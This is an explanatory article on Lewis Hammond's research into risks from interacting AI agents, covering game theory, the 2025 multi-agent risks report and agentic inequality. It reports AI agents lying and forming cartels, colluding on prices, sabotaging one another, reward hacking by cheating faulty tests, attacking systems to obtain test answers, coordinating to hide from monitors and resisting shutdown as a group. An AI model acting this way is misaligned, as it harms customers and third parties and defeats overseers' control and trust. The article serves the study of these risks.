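# Lewis Hammond's research on the risks of interacting AI agents

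## What Hammond studies, and the programme around it

Lewis Hammond is an artificial intelligence (AI) researcher and research director of the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds and carries out research on how AI systems cooperate with each other and with people. He studies what can go wrong when many AI agents act for different people at once. An agent here is an AI system that pursues goals with some autonomy, taking actions as well as answering questions. Its principal is the person or organisation it acts for. Much AI safety research concerns alignment, the problem of getting one agent to do what its principal wants. Hammond's central claim is that solving alignment would still leave a large class of harms, because agents that are each safe alone can cause harm together.

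One reason is that principals want different things. Two agents that bid loyally for the same scarce item will bid against each other, and making them more loyal does not help. Errors can also compound. If fifty agents pass a piece of work down a line and each gets its part right 99% of the time, the whole job comes out right only about 60% of the time (0.99 to the fiftieth power), assuming the errors are independent and nobody downstream catches them. A second copy of the same model is also not a dependable check on the first. William Anderson (2026) argues in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that when one instance of a model goes wrong in some context, other instances are likely to go wrong too, so monitors should be different models, ideally from different families.

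An agent can also split a harmful job into harmless-looking pieces and give them to other agents, which see no reason to refuse. Anderson, a research strategist at the Foundation, therefore calls safety "non-compositional", meaning that a group may lack the safety properties of its members and may have dangerous capabilities that no member has.

Part of the claim is a forecast. In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* (2026), Hammond wrote that most current cases still involve teams of agents under a single principal, and that ecosystems of agents with many principals are only beginning to appear. Compounding errors and dangerous combinations can arise within one company's team of agents, but clashes between principals can arise only where agents serve different ones.

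### Games, equilibria and the Pareto frontier

Hammond works on these problems mostly with game theory. A game is a mathematical description of who can do what, who knows what, and how much each party values each outcome. In the simplest case for his purposes, everybody has the same goal. For example, two drivers meet on a road, and each can keep left or keep right. If both keep left or both keep right, each gets 1; otherwise, each gets 0.

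A Nash equilibrium is a choice of strategy for every player such that no player gains by changing their own alone. Both drivers keeping left is one, and both keeping right is another. In a third, each driver tosses a coin. Neither gains by switching, because both sides of the road are equally good against a coin-tosser, but the drivers fail half the time. An equilibrium can therefore be stable and bad. Two agents can also fail by playing strategies from different good equilibria, as when a careful British driver keeping left meets a careful French driver keeping right on an unmarked road. Game theorists call it miscoordination when agents with the same goal fail to achieve it together.

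Most dealings between strangers are mixed-motive settings, in which the parties' interests partly agree and partly differ. The standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose two agents, A and B, work for different people (their principals) and query the same ticket website, which slows down as traffic grows. Each agent can hold back or flood the site with requests. The first number in each cell is the value to A's principal, and the second is the value to B's.

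| | B holds back | B floods |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A floods** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever B does, A's principal does better if A floods (5 instead of 3 if B doesn't flood, and 1 instead of 0 if B does). The same is true for B. In the only Nash equilibrium, both agents flood and each principal gets 1, when both could have had 3. Neither agent made a mistake, and each did what a well-aligned agent should do for its own principal, so alignment with principals cannot be the remedy.

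The Pareto frontier consists of the outcomes in which nobody can do better without somebody else doing worse. Here 3, 3 is on the frontier and 1, 1 is not. The lopsided outcomes 5, 0 and 0, 5 are also on it, so an outcome on the frontier can be unfair.

Selfish agents can cooperate if they are likely enough to meet again. Suppose each round is followed by another with probability *d*, and each agent holds back until the other floods, then floods in every later round. Holding back throughout has an expected value of 3/(1 − *d*). Flooding now is worth 5 in this round and 1 in each later round, for an expected total of 5 + *d*/(1 − *d*). Holding back is at least as good when *d* is one half or more. Cooperation also requires that each agent can recognise the other, because an agent that can return under a new name has no reason to hold back. Much of the practical work around Hammond, on identity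 and reputation for agents, addresses this need for recognition.

Cooperation can also be unwanted. If the two players in the table are sellers and "hold back" means "keep prices high", the outcome 3, 3 is a cartel at the customers' expense. Hammond's field calls unwanted cooperation between AI systems "collusion".

In a constant-sum game, the payoffs add up to the same total in every outcome, as in chess when a win counts 1, a draw a half and a loss 0. One player can gain only if the other loses, so every outcome lies on the Pareto frontier and the players have no reason to cooperate. The driving game and the constant-sum game are the two ends of a scale, and the report *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), which Hammond led, sorts failures by where the agents' incentives fall on it.

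### Hammond's positions and the Foundation

Hammond studied mathematics and philosophy at Warwick as an undergraduate and took a master's in artificial intelligence at Edinburgh, according to his University of Oxford staff profile. He began a doctorate (DPhil) at Oxford. A speaker's note for his talk *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* lists Michael Wooldridge, Alessandro Abate and Julian Gutierrez as his supervisors.

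It is unclear whether Hammond has finished his DPhil. In his talk *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2023), he said he was finishing the degree "at the moment", but nearly two years later, in November 2025, GovAI (the Centre for the Governance of AI, where he is an affiliate) still listed him as a DPhil candidate. His Oxford profile is not reliable evidence either way, because in December 2025 it still listed him as affiliated with the Future of Humanity Institute, which closed in 2024. He still holds his post at the Foundation. In *CAIF Appoints First CEO* (Fernández Ashman, September 2026), the chair of the trustees, Gillian Hadfield, referred to him as research director.

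The Cooperative AI Foundation began in 2021 with a $15 million commitment from Macroscopic Ventures, a philanthropic funder. Its stated mission is to understand and control "the extent to which" AI systems cooperate, a wording that allows for reducing cooperation as well as increasing it. It had no chief executive until Brigit Goebelbecker, previously a strategist at the UK's AI Security Institute, took up the post in October 2026. In the job advertisement, *Chief Executive Officer* (2026), the Foundation explained that it was hiring because advanced agents were entering society much sooner than it had expected, and its research priorities, and even its understanding of what "cooperative AI" means, might have to change.

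Some of the Cooperative AI Foundation's grants are small. In 2024–25 it spent $34,147 to support two junior researchers on a mentoring programme, according to its *A Look At Our Recent Partnerships To Support Early-Career Researchers* (2025). In a joint funding call in June 2026, the Foundation, Google DeepMind, the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences and the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) offered up to $10 million, with support from Google.org, Google's charitable arm. Applicants could ask for up to $300,000 for exploratory work or up to $1 million for larger projects, over one to two years.

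The call asked for proposals in four areas:

- sandboxes and testbeds, such as virtual marketplaces, in which researchers can compare methods;
- the science of agent networks, including how collective capabilities emerge and how networks become volatile;
- stress tests of the protocols for identity, reputation and commitment that agents use across platforms;
- methods for monitoring populations of deployed agents and limiting the harm they do collectively.

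*Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, the full text of the Cooperative AI Foundation's call, says that market forces will deal with some of the problems. Companies that sell agents have every reason to make them work well together, which is an obvious objection to spending charitable money here. But one of the call's selection criteria is whether a "market, coordination, or incentive failure" makes a commercial solution unlikely. In the ticket website example, a company will pay to stop its own agents from crashing, but it gains nothing by making its agent hold back while the others flood the site. Companies could join a project but not lead one. Applications closed on 8 August 2026, and the funders planned to announce awards in the autumn.

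Google DeepMind, which has a commercial interest in agents, acknowledges in *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) that most safety evaluations test models in isolation, and that tools to predict and measure sudden changes in the behaviour of large groups of agents do not yet exist.

### Which problems to work on first

In August 2026, at the Cooperative AI Foundation's summer school in Toronto, Hammond spoke about research priorities to 45 early-career researchers and professionals. According to the Foundation's *'Cooperative AI Summer School 2026' Event Recap* (2026), he said that researchers choosing a project should consider how future AI capabilities could change the importance of the problem, whether the results have dual uses, and whether the research could backfire.

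The point about capabilities matters because AI advances faster than the research does. Misunderstandings between weak models may disappear on their own as the models improve. Collusion may well become a bigger problem, since more capable agents should be better at hiding it. A researcher who ranks the two problems by how often they occur today could easily spend a year on the wrong one.

Dual use is almost unavoidable in this field. A mechanism that lets agents make binding promises also lets them make binding threats, and the skill that gets two agents to 3, 3 in the table is just as useful to a cartel. Anderson describes a case of backfire involving Claude. Its developer, Anthropic, trained it to resist exploitation by hostile agents, which had looked like a plain safety improvement, and also gave it training specific to business. Claude then lied, formed illegal cartels and refused to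 pay refunds in Vending Bench Arena, a simulated contest between businesses run by AI. Anthropic traced the behaviour to those two kinds of training, and it disappeared when the company left them out for a later model, Opus 4.8.

Hammond's talk picked out several promising areas, including multi-agent evaluations, the detection and prevention of collusion, and agentic inequality. Anderson reported in August 2026 that the safety documents developers publish with new models contained almost no tests of agents in groups. The exceptions were Vending Bench Arena and some basic capability tests for Anthropic's Opus 5. Collusion is hard to prevent because the obvious remedy, penalising agents whenever a monitoring model catches them, can make it worse. Anderson argues that training would then favour agents that collude more subtly or hide from the monitor together.

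Agentic inequality differs from the other two problems because it can disadvantage one side without wasting any value. When two agents haggle over the price of a used car, and both sides would rather trade than not, each extra pound on the price moves from buyer to seller, so the haggling is a constant-sum game. If the seller's agent is a much better negotiator, the buyer pays more, but the outcome is still on the Pareto frontier, so a researcher who looks only for wasted value will find nothing wrong.

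### Agentic inequality

Hammond is a co-author of *Agentic Inequality* (2025), which defines agentic inequality as disparities in power, opportunity and outcomes that come from unequal access to AI agents and from differences in what those agents can do. The paper divides the subject into availability (whether a person can get an agent), quality (how capable the agent is) and quantity (how many agents a person can deploy). Somebody with one mediocre free agent may count as having access and still be at a constant disadvantage to a firm with ten thousand good ones.

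*Agentic Inequality* argues that this inequality goes beyond the old digital divide because earlier technologies were tools, whereas an agent is a delegate. A better spreadsheet still needs a person to use it, so the owner's time limits the advantage. Delegation to agents scales without that limit, and the agents compete with one another directly. The paper also acknowledges that agents could narrow existing gaps, since they take instructions in ordinary language, and cites the quick uptake of ChatGPT in low- and middle-income countries as an encouraging precedent.

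Societies already accept that some people have better lawyers and financial advisers than others, and *Agentic Inequality* leaves open whether unequal access to AI agents should be held to a stricter standard. One proposal it discusses is "universal basic agency", which would entitle every citizen to an agent of adequate quality even if others can afford stronger or more numerous ones. The proposal draws on the philosopher John Rawls's view that justice concerns the distribution of "primary goods", things people need whatever their aims in life. In practice, caps on the power of agents could hold back innovation, and a single state provider could lock users in and weaken competition. The law is also poorly suited to dealing with a disadvantage that builds up over thousands of slightly worse deals, none of which is a wrong in itself.

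*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) cites some early evidence that the weaker agent in a negotiation predictably loses. But it leaves open whether agentic inequality is more troubling than existing kinds, and adds that agents might greatly reduce one of those, the power of online platforms over their users. Nobody can settle the question yet because the basic measurements are missing. The August 2026 revision of *Agentic Inequality* asks for some of them: deployment rates by income, performance gaps between free and premium agents, and controlled contests between agents of different capability.

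### Mentoring at MATS

In the summer of 2025, Hammond supervised a study of the last sort at MATS, a programme in which junior researchers work full-time on AI safety under experienced mentors. He mentored Joie Zhang on a project about negotiations between large language models, the systems behind most current agents. According to the abstract in MATS's *MATS 8.0 Research Projects* (2025), little is known about how a gap in capability affects exploitation. Zhang set out to measure this effect as a scaling law, a curve that relates how capable a model is to how far it can persuade weaker models to act against their own interests. If exploitation rises steeply with the gap, giving everybody a basic agent would protect them poorly against people who own the best ones, but it might be enough if the curve flattens. The abstract describes the planned work and doesn't report results.

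Hammond has also worked with Akash Agrawal. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* (2026) describes Agrawal as a MATS research scholar who studies how safety properties compose across agents. With Hammond and Ebadian, he has shown that agents that each accept correction and shutdown can resist both as a group.

MATS divides its programme into streams, each with a research agenda and one or more mentors. According to MATS's *Autumn 2026* (2026), the most recent round ran for ten weeks in Berkeley and London, from 28 September to 4 December 2026, and fellows could expect at least an hour a week with their mentor. Applicants needed no previous experience in AI safety, although individual streams set further requirements. Fellows who do well can apply for a funded extension of six to twelve months. Outside MATS, Hammond was one of the mentors on a Foundation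 fellowship in Africa that ended in June 2026. In August, Anderson wrote that the Foundation was looking to hire experienced researchers and to mentor junior ones.

### Identifiers, visibility and the 2026 governance memo

Agents that meet repeatedly can sustain cooperation only if they can tell who they are dealing with. Two earlier papers that Hammond co-wrote, both featured in GovAI's *Lewis Hammond*, start from a lack of this kind of information. *IDs for AI Systems* begins with the problem that the information people need to decide whether to deal with an AI system may not exist or may be inaccessible. For instance, a user may have no way to check whether a system holds a given safety certificate. *Visibility into AI Agents* addresses how people increasingly delegate commercial, scientific, governmental and personal activities to systems that work with little supervision.

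The Foundation returned to both themes in a memo published in September 2026, after a workshop it held with the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, at a conference in Paris. Forty experts in governance, policy, ethics, law and technical research attended the workshop. According to the summary in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Memo* (2026), the memo proposes action under five headings.

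| Heading | Proposal |
|---|---|
| Identify | Standard agent IDs and model registries, so that investigators can trace an action to whoever is accountable |
| Evaluate | Tests and sandboxes for how agents behave with other agents, including conflict, collusion and hostile influence |
| Monitor | Continuous monitoring, and automatic containment that works at the speed of the agents |
| Report | Channels for reporting incidents before they grow into wider failures |
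| Incentivise | Liability rules, insurance and procurement standards that reward responsible behaviour |

The list is sensible but gives little detail on who should do what. The Foundation devoted an online seminar to that question on 10 September 2026, *When AI Agents Meet* (2026), with Hammond among the listed speakers. The last heading may matter most, because liability and insurance can change a firm's payoffs by making it bear the cost of its agent's flooding.

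Identifiers have limits. A person who cheats can still be recognised later, but an operator can copy an agent, restart it under a new name, or put a different model behind the old name. A poster that earned Botao Hu an honourable mention at the 2026 summer school drew on work whose title includes the claim that language model agents "lack grounding for reputation mechanisms". The 2025 report also warns of dangerous capabilities or goals "that cannot be ascribed to any individual". A registry of individual agents cannot record these, even if it can show which agent sent which message.

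## The 2025 report: how groups of AI agents fail

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* develops Hammond's central claim in detail. Hammond wrote it with 43 co-authors from universities, AI companies and research institutes, and being a co-author did not imply agreement with every claim. The report was largely a forecast when it came out in February 2025. Hammond wrote in *New Report*, the Cooperative AI Foundation's announcement, that most of the dynamics it describes had not yet emerged. By the end of 2026, researchers had tested several of them, and a few had occurred in real incidents.

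### Two questions, three failures

The authors sort failures by asking whether the agents share a goal and whether we want them to cooperate.

| | Agents share a goal | Agents' goals partly differ |
|---|---|---|
| **We want them to cooperate** | Miscoordination | Conflict |
| **We do not want them to cooperate** | Collusion | Collusion |

Fully opposed goals have no column, because agents in a constant-sum game have no joint gain to miss.

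In the report, miscoordination occurs only among agents that have exactly the same goal. Two teammates who win or lose together meet this condition, but two agents competing for a single prize don't, because each wants to win it for itself. People rarely share a goal so completely, since even teammates may care who scores. But a developer can easily give fifty agents an identical goal, so miscoordination is most likely within a team of agents that works for one principal.

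Conflict here means any outcome of a mixed-motive setting that is off the Pareto frontier, so at least one party could do better without making another worse off. This includes wars and lawsuits, but also an overfished lake, or a town where every AI assistant reserves a table at every restaurant so that its user can choose later. Everyone in the town could do better, even though nobody is fighting.

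The report defines collusion as any unwanted cooperation between AI systems, whereas lawyers and economists usually use the word for secret deals. The definition doesn't require intent either, because it is hard to tell what a pricing algorithm intends. Deciding which cooperation is unwanted requires a judgement from outside the game. A price cartel is on its members' own Pareto frontier, meaning that no member could do better without another doing worse. It counts as a failure only because it harms customers, who are not players in the game.

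Hammond and his co-authors expect progress in AI to affect these failures differently. Better communication should make miscoordination rarer, except where there is no time to talk. Agents with the same goal have no reason to deceive each other, so one can announce what it will do and the rest can adjust. With conflict and collusion, the agents' goals are themselves at odds with the outcome we want, and greater capability may make things worse. In the ticket website example, a more capable agent still does best for its principal by flooding the site.

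### Miscoordination on the road and in committee

Hammond and his co-authors ran their own experiment on miscoordination. They trained two copies of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI language model, on the driving rules of two different countries. One copy learned to pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle, as in the United States, and the other learned to pull over to the left, following the Indian rule. In each simulation, an ambulance came up behind the two drivers on a two-lane road. A vision model described the scene in words to both drivers, and each chose a move such as "move to right lane". Two copies without the extra training blocked the ambulance in 2 of 40 simulations (5%), while the two with it blocked the ambulance in 31 of 40 (77.5%).

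The result was almost inevitable, because training had given the drivers opposite habits and they had no chance to agree on a side. Still, it shows that training each agent to act correctly in its own setting can make the pair perform worse together. The report calls the experiment simple and notes that it may not reflect real driving, which involves complex sensors and continuous control.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) gives better evidence on whether capable models miscoordinate less. Its researchers divided the facts behind a decision, such as whom to hire, among four agents. The facts that all four knew favoured the wrong option, and only one agent knew each decisive fact. Groups of Mythos 5, the best performer, chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups of the other models only 17–36%. Capability helped, as the 2025 report predicts,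 but even the best groups did worse than a single agent with all the facts, which was almost always right.

### Conflict over shared resources

For conflict, the report draws on GovSim, a simulation that Piatti and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse*. Five agents running the same language model share a lake of fish, a pasture or an environment that can absorb only so much pollution. Each agent's goal is to take as much as it can, but the resource collapses if they take too much together. Piatti and colleagues tried 15 models, and the best kept the resource going in only about 54% of cases.

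One explanation is greed. An agent takes too much, the others respond by taking more, and the stock runs out. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) raises another possible explanation, that the agents cannot foresee the long-term effects of what they take. The remedy it describes is to tell each agent in its instructions how much everybody can take before stocks shrink next month. The cause matters for the forecast about capability because smarter agents may be greedier but should also have more foresight. In GovSim, only the largest and most powerful models ever reached a sustainable outcome.

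Newer models rarely cooperate when a game is played only once. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested six models on four dilemmas, including the Prisoner's Dilemma and a game about contributing to a public good, and told each model to maximise its own points. On a scale from 0% (everybody defects, or acts selfishly) to 100% (everybody cooperates), the average result was 7%. The recent models defected almost every time, while the older GPT-4o still cooperated about half the time in most of the games. This fits the warning that capability can make conflict worse.

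Tewolde and colleagues then added mechanisms that leave the original moves available but can make cooperation pay.

| Mechanism | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | Players meet once | 7% |
| Reputation | Players change partners each round and see a new partner's past moves | 32% |
| Repetition | The same players meet again with 80% probability after each round | 59% |
| Mediation | A third party with a published plan moves for everyone who delegates to it | 70% |
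| Contracts | Players agree on payments that depend on their moves | 80% |

They also simulated a population in which better-scoring models gradually displaced the others. Cooperation rose to 90–100% under repetition, mediation and contracts. Without such a mechanism, the little cooperation there was mostly disappeared. So a capable selfish agent may well cooperate if the rules reward cooperation.

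The poor result for reputation is a problem for proposals to give agents IDs, since one purpose of an ID is to let an agent build up a record. A fuller record, which also covered the past partners of a player's partners, did even worse, at 23%. The models cooperated less with a partner who had just cooperated than with one who had no history. IDs may still help investigators trace harm, but agents may need to learn how to use a reputation before it can do much to increase cooperation.

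*CoopEval* also bears on an objection to the 2025 report's use of game theory. Hammond and his co-authors concede that it is contentious to describe agents as "selecting" among equilibria, or to assume that anyone can always identify the right one. They reply that their argument does not depend on this description, because many situations have several reasonable outcomes and it is hard to make sure that agents reach a particular one. Tewolde and colleagues proved that all four kinds of mechanism can support full cooperation in equilibrium, provided that further rounds are likely enough where the game repeats. But universal defection remains an equilibrium too, and the measured results ranged from 23% to 80%. A designer can therefore use the theory to learn what is possible, but can learn little from it about what the agents will do. For example, GPT-4o sometimes worked out that one move was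 best whatever the others did, then picked a move at random to "stay unpredictable".

Anthropic has studied conflict between agents in more realistic settings. In one experiment, agents managed queues of jobs on a system with limited capacity. In one run, they made 2.4 million job requests and the system accepted 117, much like the flooded ticket website. In another experiment, three copies of one model had instructions to rewrite the same program in three different programming languages. Each soon assumed that the others were obstructing it on purpose, and they began to sabotage each other's work. In most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the conflict ended by force or was never resolved, but 98% of runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce. This is evidence against a simple rule that smarter agents fight more, although Mythos-class models often locked their rivals out before making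 peace.

### Collusion at the petrol pump

In 2017 many German petrol stations began using software that adapts their prices to data on competitors, past prices and the weather. According to the 2025 report, margins over wholesale prices then rose by 9% in markets with more than one station, and by 28% in markets with exactly two. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) reported these figures in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. They did not know when each station had adopted the software, so they inferred it from abrupt changes in how the station set prices.

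In the working paper, Assad reports that margins in two-station markets rose by 28% when both stations adopted the software and did not change when only one did. Stations with no competitor saw no increase. If the software were just better at judging what drivers would pay, a monopolist or a lone adopter should have gained too. This pattern, more than the size of the increase, makes learned collusion the likelier explanation, though margins alone don't show how the algorithms arrived at it.

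Language models collude more readily. Anthropic gave three to eight agents the same wholesale price and told each to maximise its own profits. When the agents could message each other privately, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When the researchers removed every direct channel, the agents still matched each other's prices to the penny by reading a public list of offers, so a regulator could not have stopped them by banning private messages.

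### Seven ways to get there

The authors also describe seven risk factors, mechanisms through which any of the three failures can arise, largely whatever the agents' goals.

Information asymmetries arise when one agent knows something that another does not. Suppose a seller's agent will accept anything above £50, and the buyer is equally likely to value the item at £60 or £100. Asking £60 guarantees a gain of £10. Asking £100 gains £50 half the time, or £25 on average, so the seller's agent asks £100. Half the time, a sale that would have suited both sides falls through. A more intelligent seller would ask the same price, which is why the authors do not expect general progress in AI to solve the problem.

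Network effects depend on how agents are connected. For example, a small error can grow as it passes from one agent to the next. In an experiment for the report, GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrote 100 news articles in different styles. After each rewrite, it was tested on whether it could still answer ten factual questions about the original. The share of correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite.

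Selection pressures from training and from the choices of developers and users determine which kinds of agent survive. In an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes, agents played a repeated social dilemma, and later generations could inherit successful strategies. Populations of Claude kept cooperating 80–90% of the time, while populations of GPT-4 started at around 70% and declined.

Destabilising dynamics appear when agents keep reacting to one another. On 6 May 2010, for example, the American stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes amid a surge of high-speed algorithmic trading. Later studies concluded that the algorithms had not caused the crash, but the algorithms are widely thought to have contributed to it.

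Agents lose deals when they cannot earn trust by making binding promises, but the ability to bind themselves also lets them make binding threats. The Soviet Union built its "Dead Hand" system to guarantee nuclear retaliation even if its leaders could no longer give the order. This made the deterrent more credible but would have left little chance of stopping a launch triggered by mistake.

Emergent agency means that a group has abilities or goals that none of its members has. The report gives a hypothetical example of moderation bots on a social network. Each bot only raises engagement or filters out content that users dislike, but together they shift users' political views. The report describes this as speculative, and emergent agency is the only factor for which it gives no case study.

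Multi-agent security covers attacks by groups of agents and attacks on them. Thousands of weak machines can already knock a website offline by sending it more traffic than any of them could produce alone. Agents that adapt and coordinate could make such attacks stronger. An assistant that holds the private data of whoever it works for is also a new target.

The report acknowledges that the factors overlap, and its table lists GovSim under conflict, selection pressures, and commitment and trust. The overlap does little harm in a checklist, but adding up the incidents under each heading would count some of them more than once. *Risks and controls for multi agent systems* (2026), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, sorts the risks by who governs the agents. That probably makes it easier to assign responsibility, because a company usually knows which agents it controls.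 It may know less about whether their incentives clash, as Anthropic's three rewriting agents show.

A more serious limitation is that the report leaves out almost all the benefits of groups of agents. The authors acknowledge this and offer the report as a complement to work on those benefits. The omission matters if somebody uses the list to argue for restrictions, because the fair comparison is often with people, who also overfish lakes and start wars. The report does mention that AI systems could mediate disputes. *CoopEval*'s 70% for mediation is modest evidence for this, especially since the models drafted the mediators' plans themselves.

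### Cheating that spreads

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) is the best test so far of how bad behaviour spreads through a network. Reward hacking means exploiting a flaw in an automated check to pass it without doing the work properly. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them running the same OpenAI model, and fixed the designs and predictions in advance. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which correct code would always fail. Vaid instructed the agents not to use tricks to pass the test, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task.

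Among agents working alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16, with a shared record of the code their teammates had submitted. When the record showed a cheat that the system had accepted, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Even when an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, 34% of the agents who then saw one cheated.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one persistent cheater in each network. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

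In the first round, 33% of team members cheated even though the record was still empty, so they had no earlier cheating to copy. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the instructions saying that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. Of 68 agents who worked alone and read that sentence, 30 cheated.

Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were more likely to cheat on a new problem in the same conversation (70% against 32%), but the difference largely disappeared when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and used only one kind of task, so the percentages may not apply to other work.

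These results strongly support the warning about network effects, but they do not fit neatly under any of the three failures, because the agents copied one another without working together and their interests did not clash. Hammond and his co-authors allowed for such cases by covering harms that come from agents' weaknesses, rather than their goals, under the risk factors.

In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied a different kind of spread and found it much easier to stop. They gave one of six coding agents a cause to promote, such as whale welfare or AI supremacy, and checked whether the others adopted it in their own notes. Harmful causes spread less well than harmless ones, and three of the models tested did not adopt AI supremacy at all. A brief warning in an agent's instructions protected it almost completely. Papadopoulos and colleagues call the risk "real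 but currently limited".

In Vaid's experiments, a warning from an honest teammate also worked well, but only if the record did not label the cheat as accepted. After the warning, 20% of agents cheated without that label and 82% cheated with it. The two studies may have had different results because a cheat helps a coding agent pass a test it is stuck on, while a stranger's cause is no use to it. In his August 2026 review of recent incidents, Anderson suggests that the *Mind Viruses* result may partly reflect how hard it is to simulate the ideas that would spread in real groups.

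### The incidents of 2025 and 2026

Anderson reviewed three incidents. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a hacking group had used a team of Claude agents in an espionage campaign. In August 2026, OpenAI researchers described how their agents had coordinated to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get the answers to a cybersecurity test. The same week, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had tried to attack a real open-source project during testing, and had coordinated with agents in other test runs.

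Anderson argues that these incidents bear out warnings in the 2025 report. The last two are clear cases of collusion, since the agents were supposed to work independently. It is less clear that the group made its members worse. The OpenAI agents were unlikely to find each other unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, and OpenAI had deliberately turned off its monitoring for the test. The agents did use one another's discoveries and might have failed without them, so the group may have had an ability that its members lacked. But its only aim was to pass the test, which is little evidence of emergent goals. Outside investigations were still under way when Anderson wrote.

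An experiment by Anthropic suggests that the gain in ability can be small. Its researchers had 45 agents with a shared forum look for security flaws in 15 open-source projects, and compared them with agents that each searched an assigned part of the code alone. The group found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens (the chunks of text that a model processes), and the separate agents found 21 using 6.5 million. The group therefore found about three times as many flaws per token, but about half of its finds lay outside the core code that the separate agents had been told to search. Within the core code, the two methods were comparable. They had only 12 flaws in common, so using both would find more than either alone. Anderson thinks coordination would matter more in a real attack, where many agents can act at once before the defenders respond.

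## Modelling incentives: causal games and delegation games

The 2025 report describes failures mostly in words and examples. In earlier papers, Hammond worked on mathematical models of the incentives behind such failures. These models predict what agents will do and how their behaviour changes when somebody changes the rules. Most of them build on the multi-agent influence diagram, a way of representing a game as a graph, which Koller and Milch (2001) introduced in *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams for Representing and Solving Games*.

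### Multi-agent influence diagrams

In the diagram, chance nodes stand for events that no agent controls, decision nodes for the agents' choices, and utility nodes for their payoffs. An arrow into a chance or utility node means that its value depends on the node the arrow comes from. An arrow into a decision node means that the agent knows the value of the node the arrow comes from when it decides. If there is no arrow from a node, the agent decides without knowing that node's value.

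In an example by Koller and Milch, Alice wants a sea view from her planned patio, but a tree in Bob's garden blocks it. She can poison the tree. Bob can see whether the tree is sick, but not whether Alice poisoned it, and he can pay for a tree doctor. The diagram therefore has an arrow from the tree's sickness to Bob's decision, but none from the poisoning. Alice needs to know how Bob would respond to a sick tree, because the doctor might save it. Bob does not need to know Alice's strategy, because the tree's chance of survival depends only on whether it is sick and whether he calls the doctor. Alice's decision therefore strategically relies on Bob's, but not the reverse.

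Koller and Milch found a way to identify these dependencies from the arrows alone. To test whether Alice's decision relies on Bob's, they add an imaginary node that controls Bob's strategy and ask whether it could still affect Alice's payoff, given her decision and everything she knows when she makes it. If it could, her decision relies on his for at least some payoffs and probabilities; otherwise, it never does. A computer can use the results to break a large game into smaller ones and solve them in order.

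An agent that sees another agent's move may still need to know the other's strategy to choose well. For example, a card player who sees an opponent bet still needs to know how often that opponent bluffs.

### What causal games add

*Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) extended these diagrams to questions about cause and effect. Once every agent has a strategy, a diagram becomes a Bayesian network. The probability of any combination of values is the product of each variable's probability given its parents, the nodes with arrows into it. A causal game is a multi-agent influence diagram for which this network is causal whatever strategies the agents choose. In a causal network, setting a variable from outside changes how that variable gets its value, but not how the other variables depend on their parents.

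Hammond and colleagues also add a node for each decision rule, which is an agent's plan for what to do in each situation it might observe. Every other variable gets a node for its probabilities. Arrows between these extra nodes show what an agent takes into account when it picks its rule. The arrows can form loops, because two agents' best rules may depend on each other. The modeller must also specify how agents choose their rules, for example by playing best responses to one another.

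The paper's main example is a job market. A worker is hard-working or lazy with equal probability, and knows which. The worker decides whether to go to university. A firm's automated hiring system sees whether the worker has a degree, but not the worker's temperament, and decides whether to offer a job. In the graph, one arrow runs from temperament to the worker's decision and another from the worker's decision to the firm's. The worker's payoff depends on temperament and both decisions, and the firm's depends only on temperament and its own decision.

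A job is worth 5 to the worker. University costs a hard worker 1 and a lazy worker 2. The firm gets 3 if it hires a hard worker and −2 if it hires a lazy one. Rejecting a hard worker costs it 1, and rejecting a lazy one costs nothing. The game has three kinds of Nash equilibrium:

| Worker | Firm | Worker's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Never goes to university | Hires everybody without a degree, and graduates with any probability | 5 |
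| Goes half the time if hard-working, never if lazy | Hires all graduates and 80% of the others | 4 |
| Always goes | Hires all graduates and at most 60% of the others | 3.5 |

In the middle one, a hard worker gets 5 − 1 = 4 with a degree and 0.8 × 5 = 4 without, so neither choice is better. A lazy worker would get only 3 with a degree, so doesn't get one. One third of the workers without degrees are hard-working, so the firm expects −1/3 whether it hires or rejects one of them. Neither the worker nor the firm gains by changing strategy alone.

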